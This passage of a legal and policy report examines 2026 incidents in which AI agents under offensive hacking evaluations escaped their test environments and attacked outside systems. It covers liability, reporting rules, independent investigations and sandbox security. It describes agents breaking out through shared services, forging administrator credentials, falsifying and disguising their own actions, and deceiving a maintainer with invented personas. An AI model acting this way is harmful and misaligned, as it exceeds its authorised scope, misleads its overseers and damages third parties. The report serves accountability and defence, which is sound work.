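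The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI is harder to fit to the statutes. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the 15 systems that ran the package fetched it themselves, without the model contacting them. Publishing it looks more like the American offence of sending a harmful program, which requires intentional damage, than like a break-in. The model's next step, logging in to a security vendor's database with leaked credentials, was ordinary unauthorised access.

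AISI's incident is the most awkward for the tester because AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI had also not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. This is closer to Alston & Bird's case of vague instructions, where the firm expects the argument to depend on whether the break-in was foreseeable. But even if AISI should have foreseen an attack, that does not show that anyone there knew one would happen.

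Much of what AISI's agents did may not have been unauthorised access. Opening GitHub accounts under false names presumably breaks the site's terms, but anyone can open an account. The malicious code was different because it was meant to compromise other people's software. The maintainer refused the code, but that would not have protected a human attacker in Britain, because section 1 doesn't require the attempt to succeed.

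Some lawyers think prosecutors could use recklessness to get around the missing intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company might be liable under the CFAA's second offence if it switched off a model's safeguards and ran it in an environment connected to outside networks. Their argument seems to establish only recklessness, but the offence, as they correctly quote it, also requires intentional access.

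Both precedents they cite involve defendants who meant their software to reach the machines it affected, so they are weak precedents for a tester who believed its network was sealed. In one, a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. Morris didn't mean to damage them, but he designed the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. In the other, Porsche owners sued over a remote software update that the company meant to send to their cars but that caused unintended damage.

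The same gap exists in Britain. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya concludes that the intent required by section 1 seems to be missing, and asks whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be an offence. Section 3 does not fill the gap, because the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

### Continuing after a warning

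Courts can more easily find intent once a tester knows what its agents are doing. Alston & Bird mention ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions as evidence that could change the analysis. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American courts may also treat a defendant as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

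OpenAI had plenty of warnings, and it restarted the ExploitGym evaluation on 7 July knowing that agents had taken control of an internal server. It had first investigated the alerts and closed the known route. Restarting after an inadequate repair would be careless, but it would hardly be an attempt to avoid the truth. The warnings OpenAI had understood concerned its own network, and nobody has shown that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

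A prosecutor might try to combine what different employees knew, since the responders in June knew things that the leaders who handled the July incident did not. Some American courts have accepted such combined knowledge as proof that a company knew something, but others have refused to use it to establish a criminal intent that no single employee had.

If OpenAI had instead discovered the break-in on 12 July and let the agents continue for another day to see whether they finished the task, humans would have been choosing to continue unauthorised access to a company they could name. The criminal case would be far stronger, and the original lack of intent would do little to help OpenAI. Even restarting after a known attack on an outsider, without closing the route the agents had used, would be hard to explain to a jury. Mishcon de Reya expect that the next company will find it harder to say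 that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences.

Unfortunately, this approach puts testers that monitor their agents at a disadvantage, because monitoring creates evidence of what they knew. A tester that never looks can more honestly say that it knew nothing. The rule on willful blindness applies only to deliberate avoidance, and Irregular's customers seem simply not to have checked. Negligence law handles this better because it also covers what a careful tester would have discovered.

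### Which testers may attack without consent

A tester needs only the owner's consent to run a test on a closed range. The four kinds of tester differ in legal authority only when the target's owner hasn't consented.

| Tester | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | No general authority | No general authority |
| Contractor | None from a lab's contract; possibly some when acting for an authorised agency | None from a lab's contract |
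| Civilian institute | CAISSI is neither a law enforcement nor an intelligence agency | AISI has no hacking powers of its own |
| Intelligence agency | Exempt for lawfully authorised intelligence activity | Needs a warrant or other legal power |

In the United States, section 1030(f) of the CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies and by federal intelligence agencies such as the NSA. In Britain, section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* preserves powers that other laws grant, such as powers to search computers. Britain's intelligence agencies hack under warrants issued mainly under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

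Neither provision would help much after an accident. If the NSA tested a model on a closed range and the model escaped into a hospital's network, nobody would have authorised an attack on the hospital. The agency's staff would need the same defence as OpenAI's staff, that they never intended the attack. An intelligence agency's legal powers are therefore a poor reason to put it in charge of evaluations, unless the plan is to test models on real foreign targets. That possibility is less remote than it was, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reporting from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA to deploy Mythos for offensive operations.

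The American exemption covers American agencies, so it would not protect AISI, a British institute, if its agent attacked GitHub, an American company. AISI could probably claim immunity from American courts as part of a foreign government, but most people would prefer that their government's researchers not have to rely on it.

Companies and contractors have one further protection in the United States, where Justice Department policy since May 2022 has been that federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. The research must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to make that type of system safer. The university trial of ARTEMIS fits this description well, and its researchers had permission anyway. A capability evaluation is a poor fit because its purpose is to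 measure the model rather than to repair the computer the model attacks. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

Britain has no equivalent defence in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Security firms have campaigned for one for years, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at protecting researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. The official text of section 1 lists no outstanding changes. Such a defence would help people who probe real systems on purpose, but it would do little for a tester whose agent strayed outside the test, because that tester already has the better argument that it never intended to access the real system.

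### The August memorandum on private cyber operations

On 12 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's admission, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies take part in offensive hacking for the government. It was not written to give AI testers more freedom.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme against foreign criminal groups. After passing vetting and signing a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, a company can propose an operation to spy on a group's computers or disrupt them. One director from each department reviews the proposal, and the company needs written approval before anyone acts. The directors can't approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if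 it breaks its contract.

Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum's wording follows the exemption in section 1030(f). The legal theory is that the company acts for a federal agency and so shares its authority. The firm also points to language suggesting that government staff might carry out the operations themselves, with companies only proposing and supporting them. The programme's operating procedures could settle who carries out the operations. They were due in mid-October, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026).

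The memorandum does not mention AI or evaluations. It would not have covered any of the 2026 incidents, because Hugging Face is not a foreign criminal group and no official had approved an attack on it. If a company in the programme hits an American system by mistake, it has to stop, limit what it keeps and notify the government immediately.

Nothing in the programme excludes AI agents, as *Just Security* notes. A company with an approved operation might use an agent to carry it out and learn a good deal about the agent's abilities. A criminal's network would be a bad place for a first test, though it could tempt testers who are short of realistic targets because it is real, defended and doesn't require the owner's consent. Criminals often work from hijacked computers that belong to innocent people, and an agent that has trouble telling a real maintainer from a simulated one may also have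 trouble telling those computers from the criminals' own. *Just Security* sensibly proposes testing any such agent in a realistic and highly secure cyber range first. The programme may therefore create more work for offensive evaluators, but it gives them no new right to attack anyone during a test.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits since July

Prosecutors have shown little public interest in a criminal case. Tucker reported that the FBI had announced no investigation as of 24 September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a description that would exclude all the testers. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

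The executive order of 2 June directs the Justice Department to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. But the order created no new offence, as Alston & Bird point out, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the same intent.

No prosecution or settlement over the incidents appears to be public, but there has been at least one lawsuit. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." The group relies partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give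 agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST wants an injunction rather than damages, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Its case has three main parts:

1. California's own hacking law forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission.
2. A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that it acted autonomously.
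3. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff sue over another party's unlawful business practices, if the plaintiff was itself injured.

The second part removes OpenAI's most obvious excuse, but the first still requires proof that OpenAI knew about the access. The third explains why the complaint mentions dozens of staff hours spent briefing people about the incident. California's highest court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue under this law if it has to divert resources to counter an unlawful practice. OpenAI may reply that an advocacy group would brief the public anyway.

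Even a win might change less than LASST hopes, because the injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, and OpenAI presumably maintains that it never knowingly did so. An order requiring OpenAI to seal and monitor its test networks would be more useful.

Hugging Face would be a much stronger plaintiff, since the agents broke into its servers. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, which he attributes to "structural reasons". Hugging Face may also prefer OpenAI's cooperation to years of litigation.

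### Who would pay for the damage

A victim that did sue under the CFAA would face an obstacle, because the statute bars civil claims for negligent design of software. A defendant accused of building a bad sandbox would certainly cite that clause. Most victims would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim, as the legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect. The victim would have to show that the tester failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes such harm easier to foresee.

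It is less clear what precautions a court would require. Robinson (2026) lists limits on outbound connections, separation of networks and credentials, and continuous monitoring as recognised good practice, but says they are not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. Many losses, such as an hour of downtime and a deleted account, would be too small to justify the cost of a lawyer.

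Jack Nelson, a lawyer and the security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a careless lab to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison may imply a stricter rule than he intended, because a tiger's owner usually has to pay for injuries even if the cage was locked. The law treats keeping the animal as dangerous in itself. If courts applied that rule to agents run with their classifiers off, victims would not have to prove what a good sandbox looks like, and the party that chose to run the test would pay for the damage. No court has done so, and labs would object. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the labs were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

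The victim also needs evidence, but the defendant has most of it, including the transcripts. Two of Anthropic's victims had not detected the break-ins. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American rules require it to preserve relevant records. But Robinson notes that the harshest penalties for losing electronic records apply only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A tester that routinely deletes its transcripts after a month might therefore lose the best evidence with little consequence.

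When a lab has hired a contractor, the victim could sue both. The contract between them can't remove that right, but it can determine which of them ultimately pays. How Irregular and its customers divided this risk is not public. A contract that made Irregular responsible for every escape would favor the labs, but it might be worth little in a large case if Irregular couldn't pay. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, far less than its customers have. It also reused the same scenario across labs, so one mistake could lead to several claims at once.

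A better contract would make each company pay for failures in the part of the test it controlled and require both to keep the transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler also advises companies to require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment, even if they have no contract with that vendor.

Cohen and colleagues advise testers to record why they disabled each safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also be the plaintiff's strongest evidence if it shows that somebody identified the danger and went ahead with a weak sandbox. Running the test in that sandbox would be reckless with or without the record, so a tester worried about this should fix the sandbox.

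Insurance may not cover the lab or the contractor when an agent breaks into a real system. The law firm Vorys tells clients to check for gaps in their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies. A cyber policy may be written mainly for attacks on the policyholder, but here the policyholder's own agent is the attacker. A professional liability policy may cover a contractor's mistakes towards its client but not towards a stranger whose website shares a name with a fictional company. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate or criminal acts, and they could dispute whether that exclusion applies when an agent is told to hack and hacks the wrong company. The lab and the contractor should each get their insurer's written answer to that question before the first run.

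## Reporting and investigating a test that reached outsiders

A tester that never meant to attack an outsider probably has a good defence to a hacking charge, but it may still have to report the attack. This duty depends mainly on how much harm the model did and, in California, on whom the model deceived. Most of the 2026 escapes seem to fall below the American reporting thresholds.

| Rule | In force | First report due | Who receives it |
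|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police) |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
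| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | For companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same |

None of these rules makes a developer tell the organisation that its model attacked.

### California and New York

SB 53 is the bill number of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

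- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
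- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply when nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. It has an exception for an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. A lab that tests whether its model will lie to its overseers therefore doesn't have to report the lie. The tests that went wrong in 2026 were designed to elicit hacking, so the exception shouldn't apply if a model deceives the lab during a test of that kind.

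Only OpenAI's incident plausibly qualifies. Its agents forged administrator credentials, and some falsified parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than its staff, which is what the outside reviewers concluded from the agents' reasoning. That reply is weak for the credentials, because forging them got around the company's controls whatever their purpose. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the incident revealed no increase in risk. If the incident was reportable, the 15-day deadline passed by 4 August, because OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July.

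The break-ins during Irregular's tests almost certainly did not qualify, because nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

In AISI's incident, Claude Mythos 5 invented several people and disguised its earlier activity to deceive a volunteer programmer. California's definition covers only deception of the developer, so a model can deceive anyone else without triggering a report unless the consequences are very serious. AISI and Irregular had no duty to report either, because they don't develop frontier models.

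A report to California needs to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file one too, so Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion itself. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, and the first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027. No report about the summer's incidents appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

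New York's law came too late to cover these incidents and would probably have added little. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered autonomous behavior that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. That definition would have fitted the Hugging Face intrusion well and AISI's incident fairly well. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced it with one close to California's. Developers will have to report faster under New York's law than under California's, but on much the same narrow set of events.

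### Europe's wider definition

Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An hour of downtime does not meet this definition. The last category might cover some of the break-ins, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and Claude Opus 4.7 read the personal data of a real website's users. That would depend on whose data it was, which is not public.

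The Code of Practice is much clearer. It adds a "serious cybersecurity breach" involving the model to the incidents a company must report, and gives the company five days to make its first report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code.

The Hugging Face intrusion surely counts as a serious breach, and OpenAI's five days would have ended on 25 July. Claude's entry into a security vendor's live database probably also counts, which would have given Anthropic until 29 July. AISI's incident is harder to classify, since the most serious attack failed. OpenAI might also dispute that the Act applies to its unreleased prototype.

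No filing under the European rules appears to be public. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that any reports it had were incomplete.

The American and European deadlines both start when the company learns what happened, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests gets more time to report. One of the break-ins in Irregular's environments happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, so a five-day deadline would not have started for seven months.

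### What METR could examine at OpenAI

A company writes its own incident report. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for an outside account.

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, with Redwood Research taking part. The agreed investigation covered seven questions, almost entirely about the models rather than the company, including which models were involved, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid what they were doing. It did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the compromise extended, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded.

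METR originally had two days on OpenAI's premises and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in its drafts that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the run that had produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. This was a good check on what OpenAI had handed over, but METR could do it only because OpenAI kept agreeing to provide more.

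The investigators could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers, and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. The attacking agents' transcripts were far too long to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that Sol tended to accept the agents' view of events uncritically, and they say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

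The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. It traced how the agents had collaborated and found that they often recognised the attack was out of scope. It also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained an action that an agent had disguised, though all the disguised actions the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI, which could redact the report, allowed the investigators to quote thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report. According to METR, any other removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

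In the review of OpenAI's own conduct, the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes, and OpenAI gave oversight to its Safety and Security Committee. CrowdStrike may well have been rigorous, but it was advising OpenAI and did not publish a separate report alongside METR's.

### The unfinished reviews at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic offered METR better terms. It agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would help show whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern. Its staff may share confidential information with the investigators. In July, Anthropic was also discussing letting METR run the models involved, which METR could not do with OpenAI's prototype.

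The fourth incident came to light during preparations for the review. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and extending it formally requires both sides to agree, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. The eight weeks should have ended by late November, and no METR report on the incidents appears to have come out by early December.

Less is known about the British review. In August AISI said it intended to work with METR and that the two were still settling the scope. Neither the terms nor any findings appear to be public. AISI has published a lot about its own mistakes, so METR would add most by checking what AISI has described only briefly, such as how it came to accept the risk of open internet access.

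### Can a reviewer be independent of its host?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test, because there are now several and the terms have changed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than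 the public evidence suggested.

It is to Anthropic's credit that it let this through. Still, readers see only the reviews that a company decides not to veto.

Newer terms deal with that problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

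Two reviews followed on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

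Greater access let METR learn more, but METR could show readers less of what it learned, so readers have to trust it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside.

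The social ties are a fair concern, but they have not produced lenient reviews so far. Money looks like a smaller problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free computing. In August, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a lab's goodwill.

It still can't do its work without that goodwill, and Gyges is most persuasive on this point. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR was candid about the effect in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. The investigators knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt that, but an investigator with a legal right of entry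 would not have faced that trade-off.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

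OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and denies any connection with the three employees' views. That may be true. A company that gives an evaluator access can reasonably set rules about what employees send to the evaluator, and outsiders can't judge whether the three broke those rules without seeing the messages.

But the next investigation could suffer whichever side is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In August, METR had praised the OpenAI researchers it interviewed as forthcoming, but an employee asked for such an interview now has good reason to consult a lawyer first.

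Anthropic's written permission for staff to share confidential information with METR is a sensible protection against this kind of dispute, as long as it also makes clear what they may not share. California's SB 53 offers less protection. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they take certain serious concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR.

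### What an air accident investigator would do differently

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes in the United States, so the airline doesn't choose its own investigator. The Board decides what to examine and can subpoena records and witnesses. It includes the airline and the manufacturer as parties to the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but it analyses the evidence and writes the conclusions itself. It investigates to prevent another accident. American courts can't admit its report in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to be defensive.

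With such powers, an investigator could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June, a decision outside METR's remit. The investigator could also have treated the break-ins in Irregular's environments as one case. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI, Meta and Google had incidents with the same contractor. Someone who could question Irregular and all four labs would be much more likely to find out whether the incidents shared a cause.

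Trade secrets would not rule out an AI investigator, who could protect training methods much as the NTSB protects cockpit recordings. The NTSB is not allowed to release the recordings to the public, but it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. Unlike in METR's reviews, the investigator, working under a law, would decide what readers need to see.

Aviation also has international rules for investigating accidents that involve several countries. The country where the accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may send representatives. A similar rule would be useful for AI tests, since AISI's incident involved a British tester, American models and an American website. Britain would need to choose carefully where to put its investigator. Its air accident branch belongs to the Department for Transport, but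 an AI equivalent inside AISI's department would be investigating its colleagues.

Copying air accident investigations has drawbacks. Full air accident reports often take a year or more, and a lab would have replaced its model several times by then, so early public findings would matter more than they do in aviation. Governments would also have trouble hiring staff. METR's investigators are among the few people with the right experience, and even they had to rely heavily on an AI model. The investigator could hire METR, much as the NTSB draws on manufacturers, but keep for itself the power to demand access.

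### Investigating incidents before auditing companies

METR made its own proposal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers could run the models and analyse training data. By then METR had recorded 44 cases in which a large developer's agents defied their users, escaped from a test or fabricated results. METR's agreement with OpenAI, signed on 29 July, fell well short of the proposal.

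In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch goes further, calling for independent or semi-independent auditors to watch all internal use of AI models, mandatory logs for untested models, and mandatory reports of serious incidents. Continuous auditing might have revealed before July that monitors were missing at OpenAI. But it would also give outsiders permanent access to systems that spies would want to enter. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but employee-like access to several labs would make it a far more attractive target.

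Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks talk of auditing is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that an auditor needs settled standards, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor's certificate would therefore rest on private judgment. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public so that other researchers can dispute it.

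This is a good argument against relying on a reviewer's verdict that a lab's models are safe, particularly when the lab has redacted most of the evidence. It applies much less to an incident, which raises ordinary factual questions such as when an alert fired, who read it, whether the network was open and whom the company told. Investigators in other industries have answered similar questions for decades. Explaining why a model attacked is harder, as Anthropic's and AISI's long studies showed, but an investigator could publish the facts while researchers still debate the model's reasoning.

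Lawmakers could therefore create a legal power to investigate before any general system of audits. It would need a wider trigger than SB 53's, such as any unauthorised access to an outsider's system by a model under test, even if it did little damage. The law would also need to require testers to keep records. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI still had the transcripts, but California's and New York's reporting rules apply whether or not a tester has kept any.

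## Security rules for the test environment

An investigation starts after a model has already reached someone outside the test. In autumn 2026 the American and Australian governments published advice on preventing this. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular had already changed how they run tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published the advice that best fits offensive cyber evaluations, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November. The advice focuses on tests where an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, and on tests where someone has reduced the model's safeguards to see the full extent of its hacking ability. Offensive cyber evaluations usually fit both descriptions.

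The American advice, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), came out four weeks earlier. It sets out ten voluntary practices and covers training as well as testing. Covering training is useful because OpenAI's agents first used a package server as a message board during training, so a lab that secured only its evaluations would have missed the start of the problem.

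### Threat modelling and approval

Threat modelling is the first of ASD's key actions. The tester works out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. In practice, the tester lists everything the agent can reach, including services it needs only incidentally, and asks what a skilled attacker would do with each.

OpenAI's list would have included Artifactory, the server that supplied its agents with software. NIST, NSA and CISA tell testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit any flaw or wrong setting. A tester who assumed the agents would only download packages from Artifactory would have seen little risk in it. The agencies also want testers to map the places where an agent could leave files or messages that outlast its run, and any channel through which it could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

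The task needs as much scrutiny as the network, because impossible tasks and careless prompts contributed to the escapes at OpenAI and AISI. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists a review of how the institute designs its evaluations among the three changes AISI made before resuming its riskiest tests. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the scenario is finished. It also plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer. This is probably the most valuable reform on its list, because Irregular and Anthropic had different ideas about whether the network was sealed.

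Somebody then has to approve the test. ASD's guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise and govern such testing, including chief information security officers. There is a good case for having one named leader sign for each test. When two companies or several teams share responsibility, each can assume that another has checked the network, but a leader who has signed the approval has a reason to ask for the results of that check.

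The approver shouldn't be the person who wants the score or sets the release date. A security chief is a better choice than the head of the evaluation team, although in a small firm one person may hold both jobs.

Approval can also become a formality. Irregular runs thousands of simulations in two or three days, too many for an executive to consider individually. A workable compromise is to approve a configuration once and require a new signature when the model, network, tools, token budget or type of task changes. A change of model should require one because AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

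### Isolation and credentials

The American isolation practices are mostly ordinary network security. An agent gets only the access its task requires. Where possible, its machines exist for a single run and it can reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway.

OpenAI has gone further since July and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which separate it from the physical computer more strongly than containers do. Two independent layers restrict network access, one around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. The company is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own boundaries. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a cached service for specific tasks.

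The second layer matters because an agent in an offensive evaluation may well defeat the first. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's outbound network controls then blocked one of them, but it got out through Artifactory. A second layer therefore works only if agents cannot bypass it through a shared service. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services its agents can still reach.

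AISI has tightened its controls on internet access with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. For most tasks, an offline copy of the necessary software should limit any loss of realism from restricting access.

ASD also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that the tester can revoke quickly. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory login. This login let them write to the server, so they could build their first message board without exploiting a security flaw. They also used it as their starting point for gaining administrator control.

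OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave notes on the server, so better credentials would have reduced the problem without solving it. Short-lived credentials also depend on a service that issues and renews them, and in June the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory's renewal service. A tester should attack that service before trusting it.

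A tester can revoke only its own credentials. The agents that entered Hugging Face used logins that strangers had left exposed online, and OpenAI could not have set those logins to expire. Keeping the agent off the internet is the useful control against stolen passwords.

### Why a prompt is not a barrier

ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The model has to interpret an instruction such as "stay inside the range", whereas a firewall blocks connections out of the range whatever the model concludes. Built-in safeguards include the model's training and any filters supplied with it, but the filters are usually off in these tests, and training did not stop Claude Mythos 5 from attacking a volunteer programmer.

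The word "solely" matters here. Under the American practices, testers should give agents clear instructions on scope and rules of engagement. The replays by AISI and Anthropic support this, as do OpenAI's early experiments with its product instructions.

The improvements were large and took very little to achieve. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so even the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI reported would leave about seven. That number is only an illustration, because the agents influenced one another. This influence also makes the remaining few more dangerous, since one agent that finds a way out can tell the rest. Testers should therefore use instructions to reduce how often the barriers are needed, but build the barriers as if the agents had never read the instructions.

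### Watching the run

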